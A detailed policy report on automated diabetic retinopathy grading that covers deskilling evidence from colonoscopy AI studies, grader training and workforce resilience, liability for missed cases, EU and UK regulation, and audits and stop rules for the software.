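*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using software on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

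The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

But the clinics changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with software, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. Busier doctors may also have searched less thoroughly, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

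With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Trials usually show that such software increases detection, so either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find. The study's data cannot show which explanation is correct. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

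Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

### Later studies found no loss

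*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before software | With software | After its removal |
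|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the researchers found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

This result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors should have been improving anyway over the roughly 17 months between the two unassisted phases, so they could have learned more slowly even though their rate didn't fall. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

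A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), detection without software did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at one centre and included no beginners, and some of the software's developers co-wrote it.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura and colleagues' study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in examinations without software. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The researchers matched patients rather than randomising them, so other differences could explain the result. Still, a programme that monitors graders' skill should measure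 detection of R2, R3 and M1 separately, because a good score for detecting any retinopathy could hide a decline in detecting sight-threatening disease.

### How far this applies to retinal graders

The colonoscopy software marks suspicious areas while the doctor is looking. Assisted reading of retinal photographs works in much the same way, so a grader who always sees the software's marks could come to depend on them. In triage, by contrast, the software selects which photographs a grader sees, but the grader can still search them without help. Someone who reads flagged sets all day also gets plenty of practice at recognising retinopathy.

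That grader gets less practice at recognising healthy eyes. Normal retinas vary, and reflections or dust on a lens can resemble disease. A grader who seldom sees healthy eyes might begin to call harmless variations abnormal. Filters that raise many false alarms would reduce this risk, since graders would still see many healthy eyes. Autonomous grading removes the practice altogether, and none of the colonoscopy studies tested what happens when doctors stop doing the work.

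No study has yet shown whether using software makes retinopathy graders better or worse at reading images without it. None of the four live-service studies in the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review measured graders' skill.

Scotland is the obvious place to look for evidence, because its human graders have worked behind a software filter since 2011. They found nearly all the retinopathy in the quality-assurance test that Fleming and colleagues analysed, which makes a collapse in skill unlikely. But to tell whether skill has changed, researchers would need comparable results from before and after 2011, preferably alongside results from England.

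### How new graders learn

Grading is a skill people have to learn, and working as a grader does not guarantee it. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* tested graders against a British reference standard before they received specific training. Their sensitivity for referable retinopathy was between 10.5% and 19.2%, depending on their level. Their specificity was 97% or more because they rarely flagged patients without it, so specificity alone would not have revealed how many cases they missed.

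*Capturing the clinical decision-making processes of expert and novice diabetic retinal graders* compared eighteen novices in Vietnam with five experts in Northern Ireland as they described their thinking aloud while grading. The experts worked more systematically, looked at all four photographs of each patient, and used tools such as red-free filters, which make blood vessels and bleeding stand out. This suggests that training has to teach these practices.

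In England, graders qualify through training and assessment. They stay qualified by reading enough patients' images and by grading test sets with known answers. They also learn from disagreements with other graders. Macdonald and colleagues note that secondary graders usually check 10% of normal results, but check more from trainees and from graders who fall below the standard.

A filter would preserve most of this. Trainees would see fewer normal photographs, but trainers could add stored ones. These already have final human grades, so trainees could grade a set and check their answers immediately. The proportion of photographs showing disease should be roughly the same in the training sets as in the queue the trainees will later work on, or they may learn to call too many or too few photographs abnormal.

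If software replaced the primary grader, beginners would lose their usual starting job, in which a second person checks much of their work. They would start as secondary graders instead, and no one would check their decisions to return patients to routine screening. A programme would therefore have to double-read their work until they were competent, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

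Experienced secondary graders would also lose feedback, because software that reports only "disease" gives no grade to compare with their own. Regular test sets would replace some of this feedback, although graders may read images more carefully when they know they are being tested.

Software might also help train graders. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with colonoscopy software later performed better on measures of quality. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so it is weak evidence. This kind of training suits retinal grading because a trainee can grade a photograph first and see the software's marks afterwards.

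### Who could grade if the software stopped

A software outage of a few days would do little harm. The photographs would still be usable, and graders could start with patients who already had retinopathy. A longer withdrawal, for example because a supplier closed or an update proved unsafe, would be much harder to manage.

North East London has about 100,000 screening encounters a year and 40 graders. Human grading requires about 141,000 primary and secondary readings a year, or roughly 3,500 per grader if they share the work equally. The table shows how many graders each workflow would need at that pace, and how much of the original work those graders could do if the software stopped. The table excludes arbitration and referral outcome grading.

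| Workflow | Graders needed | Share of all-human grading they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Human grading today | 40 | 100% |
| Second reader, with software doing all secondary readings | 28 | 71% |
| EyeArt as filter | 25 | 62% |
| EyeArt as primary grader | 15 | 38% |
| Human check of EyeArt's positives, higher threshold | 10 | 25% |
| Autonomous grading | 0 | 0% |

A programme that kept all 40 graders would save nothing on salaries. With EyeArt as the primary grader, each of the 40 would also read only about 1,350 sets a year and get less practice. A smaller team would give each grader more practice but leave fewer graders in reserve.

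How long rebuilding would take depends on how quickly a programme could recruit and train people. If it took a year, a programme that had cut its staff to 15 would fall behind by about 87,000 readings, the number that 62,000 patients generate under human grading. With a filter and 25 graders, the shortfall would be about 54,000 readings, or 38,000 patients. After full replacement, the programme would also have to borrow graders from elsewhere to train the newcomers, because it would have none of its own.

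Another automated grader could take over sooner than new human graders could. Macdonald and colleagues recommend a standard connection between automated graders and screening software, which would make it easier to change suppliers. A screening programme could also test a second system in advance and keep it in reserve. However, the replacement might flag many more patients, as NEC would if it took over from EyeArt.

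Programmes could also preserve skill by sending a random tenth of patients through all-human grading. With EyeArt as primary grader in North East London, this would add about 8,700 readings a year, a rise of 16%, and require 18 graders instead of 15. Graders would still see ordinary patients, and beginners could start with these cases. The programme could also compare the two pathways each month to notice if human performance began to decline.

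Supporters of automation can fairly reply that the current workforce is not a secure fallback either. Macdonald and colleagues describe growing difficulty with grader capacity in the UK, and a service that can't fill its posts will build up a backlog even if its software works. In places that have never had graders, autonomous grading doesn't take away any existing skill, and losing the software would return patients to where they were before.

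Graders might also be more likely to stay if they had less repetitive work, but the four service studies in the UK National Screening Committee's review did not measure this. They could instead become more likely to leave, because they would spend more of the day on difficult photographs and might expect further job cuts. An in-service evaluation could settle the question cheaply by recording how many graders leave and asking them why.

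## Who answers for a missed case

Suppose a 58-year-old woman attends screening with fragile new vessels growing on one optic disc. This is active proliferative retinopathy (R3A), which needs an urgent hospital appointment. She reads the eye chart well, so a rule that sends people with poor sight to a human grader does not apply to her. She receives a letter saying she has no retinopathy and should come back in a year. Seven months later one of the vessels bleeds, and she loses most of the sight in that eye.

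A case can be missed under any workflow. In North East and South East London, primary graders failed to mark 3.6% of R3A (active proliferative retinopathy) encounters as referable, and the EyeArt software missed 0.6% of proliferative cases in a later comparison. The workflow determines how many people have a chance to notice the disease and whom the patient can hold responsible if it is missed.

### The same miss in five workflows

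The table assumes a service like England's for the first four workflows and an American clinic for the last.

| Workflow | Who decided she was well | Who could have caught the miss | Who should tell her | Who is likely to pay first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter role | Software | A grader, if she was in the 10% sample | The screening service | The service, which may then claim from the maker |
| Primary-grader role | Software if it cleared her, the secondary grader if it flagged her | A grader reading the sample in the first case, probably no one in the second | The screening service | The service, with a claim against the maker only in the first case |
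| Human check of positives | Software if it cleared her, the reviewer if it flagged her | A grader, if the programme samples cleared patients; no one after the reviewer | The screening service | The service, with a claim against the maker only if the software cleared her |
| Second reader | The human reader or the arbitrator | The software or another reader | The screening service | The service, as the reader's employer |
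| Autonomous grading | Software | No one until her next examination | The clinician who ordered the test | The clinic or the maker, depending on their contract and how the clinic used the software |

In England, NHS bodies, rather than individual graders, normally pay negligence claims that arise from the graders' work. A private company that runs screening under contract may have different cover. Care providers also have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, explain what happened and apologise. This duty does not pass to the software's maker when a provider buys grading software.

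A patient whose disease was missed may find it harder to win compensation if software made the mistake. When a person has read the photographs, an expert can look at them again and judge whether a competent grader would have seen the abnormal vessels. Software has no professional standard of this kind. The patient would have to show that the product was defective, or that the screening service was careless in how it chose, set up or monitored it. One miss is weak evidence of either, because even a system that detects 99.4% of proliferative cases misses about one in 170.

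A service could remove this disadvantage by promising to judge every missed case by the photographs. If a competent grader would have seen the vessels, the service would compensate the patient, whether a person or a program had cleared her. It could then settle with the software's maker separately.

### What the software is authorised to do

Regulators authorise medical software for an *intended use*, which specifies the software's purpose, the patients it is for and often the equipment used with it. The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect more-than-mild retinopathy automatically. In its 2018 decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA explains "automatically" as "without physician assistance".

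Software that assists a reader has a different intended use from autonomous software, which researchers can test by itself. They have to test assistive software with readers, because its benefit depends on how people respond to it. The IDx-DR trial tested only the software, so it cannot show how well a doctor would do after seeing the result.

Responsibility shifts when a clinic uses assistive software as if it were autonomous, or the reverse. If the woman's clinic had let assistive software clear patients alone, it would have removed the human reader the authorisation depended on, and the maker could fairly reply that it never offered the product for that use. In the reverse case, a specialist reviews the positive results from autonomous software, as in the San Francisco Bay Area programme. If the specialist wrongly cancels her referral, the specialist has made the decision, and the maker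 should not have to answer for it.

A clinic can also use the software outside its intended use in less obvious ways. IDx-DR's authorisation specifies a single camera, the Topcon NW400, as does the 2022 clearance for its competitor AEYE-DS in Innolitics' *K221183*. Both also exclude people already diagnosed with retinopathy, so the clinic should not have used either program if the woman had background changes at her last visit.

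The FDA also left some duties with doctors. IDx-DR is available only on prescription, and its label includes instructions for physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. A doctor who orders the test is therefore responsible for what happens after the result, but not for the grading.

The FDA accepted the risk of false negatives partly because it expected later tests and annual eye examinations to catch some of them. This is weak reassurance for patients who rarely see an eye specialist, and autonomous grading is meant to reach those patients. In a small study in the same summary, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave 23 of them the same result every time. Repeating the test soon afterwards would therefore probably miss the woman's disease again, although it might be easier to detect a year later. More reassuringly, none of the people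 whose disease IDx-DR missed in its main trial had reached level 43 on the research scale, which is well short of proliferative disease.

In Europe, medical devices carry a CE mark and fall into risk classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An outside body assesses a class IIa device before it goes on sale. The class reflects only risk, so a buyer needs the maker's statement of intended purpose to find out whether the software may work without a reader. If the stated purpose is to help a clinician, triage already goes beyond it, because no clinician sees the patients the software clears. A buyer who changes a device's purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

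A CE mark does not guarantee high accuracy. Retinal Physician notes that all eight systems in the North East London comparison had one, but some missed far more referable disease than others.

### The argument that makers should pay

A family doctor who uses autonomous software usually cannot grade retinal photographs, so cannot tell when its result is wrong. The maker designed the software, chose the images it learned from and tested it. Supporters of maker liability conclude that the maker should pay when the software is wrong, since only the maker can improve it. They can add that doctors would have little reason to use the software if they might have to pay for errors they could neither detect nor prevent.

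The American Medical Association, the main national body for US doctors, holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for "system failure or misdiagnosis" and "must accept this liability" (AMA, 2019). It wants developers to carry medical liability insurance and accept responsibility in their agreements with users.

Liability for misdiagnosis would cover the woman. A maker that accepted liability only for system failure could refuse to pay her, because software that misses one proliferative case in 170 may be working exactly as advertised.

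The AMA represents doctors, who benefit if someone else pays. It campaigns to limit physicians' liability for using AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *AMA Issues New Principles*. Its argument could still be right, but a newer AMA policy complicates it. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA wants autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. A doctor who directs the tool has more control over its use, which weakens the case for holding the maker alone responsible. The two policies are compatible only if the doctor answers for deciding to use the software and for follow-up, while the maker answers for the reading.

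AMA policy does not bind companies. How much liability a maker has accepted in practice depends on its insurance and its contract with each customer. Before signing, a clinic should find out whether the maker's indemnity covers misdiagnosis or only malfunction, whether it caps payments, and whether it still applies if a patient claims years later. An indemnity that excludes off-label use may be worth little to a clinic that sometimes uses a camera the label doesn't cover.

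Accepting liability would also raise the price of the software. A programme with 100,000 encounters a year would miss about six proliferative cases at EyeArt's sensitivity. If one of those patients lost sight because of the delay and the claim cost £200,000, covering it would add £2 per encounter, compared with the £4 to £5 per person that triage might save. These claim figures are invented, and services already pay for some human misses, so the true extra cost could be much smaller.

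### Why a programme shares responsibility

Holding the maker liable suits a small clinic that buys a finished product with a fixed threshold. But a national programme chooses the system and the threshold itself, decides whether people check the negative results, and sets the time until the next appointment. Macdonald and colleagues call the choice of threshold "a finely balanced clinical decision", and a programme that makes such a decision should answer for it.

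The AMA's principles support this. They assign liability to whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm, and all applicable liability to anyone who mandates an AI system in a way that prevents others from reducing the harm. A programme that required every local service to use one system, and forbade graders from reading the image sets the system cleared, would come close to doing that.

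Because the service keeps the photographs, an investigator can often find out which decision caused a miss. In the woman's case, the investigator could rerun the same version of the software on her photographs at each threshold the maker supplies. If the software flags her at the lower threshold and the programme had chosen the higher one, the programme's choice caused the miss. At its higher threshold, EyeCheckup AI flagged only 65% of proliferative cases in North East London, so a service that used that setting for triage would have little reason to blame the maker.

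A fair contract would divide responsibility by cause:

- The maker answers if the software misreads adequate photographs at a recommended threshold, or if an unannounced update makes it less sensitive.
- The programme answers if it picks an unsuitable threshold, screens patients outside the intended use or skips its own tests.
- The service that employs the graders answers if one of them wrongly dismisses a patient whom the software flagged.

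The programme's responsibility includes checking products before it buys them. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on photographs of 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. One algorithm detected only 74% of proliferative cases, the most dangerous form of the disease. The published study did not name the products, so buyers could not tell which one this was. The North East London comparison named all eight of its systems, so a programme can much less easily claim that it could not have known how a product performed.

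Macdonald and colleagues place liability outside the scope of test accuracy research, but say it needs careful consideration before deployment. The UK National Screening Committee does not yet recommend automated grading, so England still has time to settle the terms of liability. It should do so before any in-service evaluation begins, because a missed case could harm a patient long before the evaluation ends.

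### European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight, automatic logging and risk management among the duties for standalone systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that AI-enabled medical devices can fall under both the AI Act and device law. Automated graders that need an outside assessment, as class IIa devices do, are therefore likely to count as high-risk.

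The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their makers significantly change the design. However, if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

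Grading software that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay in use at a private clinic indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, while a public screening programme using it would have to comply by August 2030. The exemption also gives makers a reason to avoid major improvements to older products, or to describe such improvements as minor.

Human oversight in this sense does not seem to require a person to read every photograph. A programme could probably meet the duty with trained staff who understand the software's limits, monitor its results and can stop it. The European Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how some of the AI Act's requirements fit with those of existing product law.

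Two changes in the 2026 regulation matter sooner. It replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support their understanding. In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, it also allows sensitive personal data to be processed by organisations that use AI, so that they can find and correct bias. That could help a screening programme compare the software's missed cases between ethnic groups.

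Compensation falls under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A patient will be able to claim from the maker without proving negligence, but she will still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her loss. Neither this directive nor the AI Act governs England's screening programme, so an English service has to rely more on its contract with the maker.

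### Whether clearing a patient is an automated decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the British rules for many automated decisions but keeps tighter limits for those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

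The software's clearance of the woman meets the first part of this test under both triage and autonomous grading, because no one looked at her photographs and a clerk who posts a letter has no meaningful involvement in the result. If a human grader reads one in ten cleared sets, the other nine are still cleared without meaningful human involvement.

It is less certain that the effect on the patient is significant enough. A programme could argue that most cleared patients are well, would have received the same letter after human grading, and are still entitled to see a doctor. But the result determines whether a patient goes to hospital now or waits a year or two for more photographs, and she can lose her sight if it is wrong. The second argument is stronger, because a patient who is wrongly cleared cannot know that she needs to seek care elsewhere.

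A programme would be wise to treat a clearance as an automated decision, even if a court might disagree. It would then write to tell patients that software alone had read their photographs, and let them request a human reading. With EyeArt, about 5,150 of every 10,000 patients would receive this letter. If 5% of them requested a human reading, graders would read about 260 more sets of photographs, a small fraction of the 8,700 readings that EyeArt saves as the primary grader.

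Positive results are different under triage, because a grader who examines the photographs and can overturn the result is meaningfully involved. Under autonomous grading, a doctor who approves the referral can judge from the rest of the record whether the patient should go, but not whether the patient has retinopathy.

### When a human answers only in name

Many people want a human in the pathway so that someone is accountable. Retinal Physician cites surveys in England and in a low-resource setting in which patients and practitioners supported AI screening provided humans kept oversight. Respondents may well imagine a person checking their own photographs. If EyeArt were used for triage in North East London, no person would check the photographs of about half the patients.

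A secondary grader who reads only flagged cases cannot answer for a patient the software cleared, because the grader never had the patient's photographs and had no reason to ask for them. Holding that grader responsible would give the patient someone to blame but would not have made the patient safer.

A second reader sees the patient's photographs but may simply accept whatever the software suggests. The usual warning sign is that the reader rarely overrules the software, but this shows little by itself, because a reader should usually agree with a program that is usually right.

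Suppose two readers each grade 1,000 sets with the software's result in view, and the software is wrong about 20 of them. Each reader overrules it 18 times. The first corrects 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly changes three correct results, which leaves eight errors. The second corrects only two and wrongly changes 16 correct results, which leaves 34 errors, more than the software made alone. The overruling rate therefore doesn't show whether a reader is a safeguard, as the first one is here.

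A programme should use stored photographs with known grades to measure how often readers overrule the software when it is wrong. It must also give readers enough time to read properly and the authority to disagree with the software without being penalised for slowing the queue. A programme that withholds this time and authority should be responsible for missed cases, regardless of whose name is on the result.

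### When one miss may be one of many

Every screening test misses some disease, so a missed case does not always mean the service went wrong. Staff still need to find out whether the same cause has affected other patients. If a grader made an error, they can check that grader's other recent work, but after a software error they may have to check every patient the same version has cleared.

In North East London, one of 40 primary graders would pass about 400 sets as normal in three months, while EyeArt would clear about 13,000. If the programme had cut its staff to the 15 graders that the primary-grader role requires, all 15 would need about three months to reread those 13,000 sets, with no time for new patients.

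A quicker method is to run the stored photographs through the previous version or a second system and have people first read the sets where the results differ. Staff can also search for patients who share a likely cause with the woman, such as the same camera or clinic. This works only if the service has recorded the software version, threshold and camera with every result. IDx-DR's server logs each transaction, according to the FDA summary, but a service should keep its own copy in case of a dispute with the supplier.

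The service should contact high-risk patients before the investigation is complete. It already has their addresses, while the software's maker may know only which clinic sent the photographs. A maker that discovers a fault therefore has to warn every clinic quickly, and the contract should set a deadline, in days, for that warning.

### Audits, updates and the power to stop

Each workflow has different blind spots, so each needs different checks.

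| Workflow | Check on cleared patients | Check on flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Filter role | Graders read a random sample mixed into their ordinary queue | The existing levels of human grading continue |
| Primary-grader role | Graders read a larger sample, at least at first | A second person rereads some patients whom the secondary grader returned to routine screening |
| Human check of positives | The programme adds a random sample | A second person rereads some cancelled referrals |
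| Second reader | A third reader checks some sets that both called normal | The service stores the reader's grade from before and after seeing the software's result |
| Autonomous grading | Outside graders read a sample pooled from many clinics | Specialists report what they found in referred patients |

Pooling results matters because a single clinic sees too few cases to detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people a year, 120 of whom have disease, with software of 87% sensitivity. The software misses about 16 of them, and a 10% sample of the cleared patients contains one or two of those. If sensitivity fell to 75%, the sample would contain three, a rise no one could tell from chance. Across 100 such clinics, the samples would contain about 160 missed cases at 87% sensitivity and 300 at 75%, and the fall would be obvious. Only the maker, a regulator or a large purchaser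 can collect results on that scale, which is another reason to give makers of autonomous software continuing duties after the sale.

Screening programmes need separate control over software updates. The FDA required IDx-DR's maker to have a protocol defining which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Those changes need a new submission before release, but smaller ones can reach clinics without one. IDx-DR also runs on a remote server, so a clinic may not notice that the software has changed. A programme's contract should require notice of every update and give the programme the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

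A test on stored proliferative cases must be large. With 100 cases, a version that detects 99.4% would typically miss at most one and a version that detects 98% would miss about two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. With 2,000 cases, the expected misses are 12 and 40. The programme can then run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on the new version's results, which Macdonald and colleagues call a silent trial. They also warn that cameras, image processing and file formats can affect performance, so a service should repeat the tests when it replaces its cameras, even if the software has not changed.

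Someone must also have the authority to stop the software, under a rule agreed in advance. Suppose the clinical lead of a programme the size of North East London must suspend automated clearing with EyeArt whenever the 10% sample contains six or more referable cases in a month, when two are expected. If misses occur at random and graders recognise them all, this rule would cause a needless stop about once every five years. If sensitivity fell to 90%, it would trigger a stop in the first month more than nine times out of ten.

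Missed proliferative cases are too rare to track with a monthly count, so even one should trigger an immediate investigation. The clinical lead should be able to return all patients to human grading that day without the software maker's agreement or a manager's approval of the extra cost. A clinic that relies on software alone needs a standing arrangement with an outside human grading service. Otherwise, it will have to either keep using software it no longer trusts or send every patient to a specialist.
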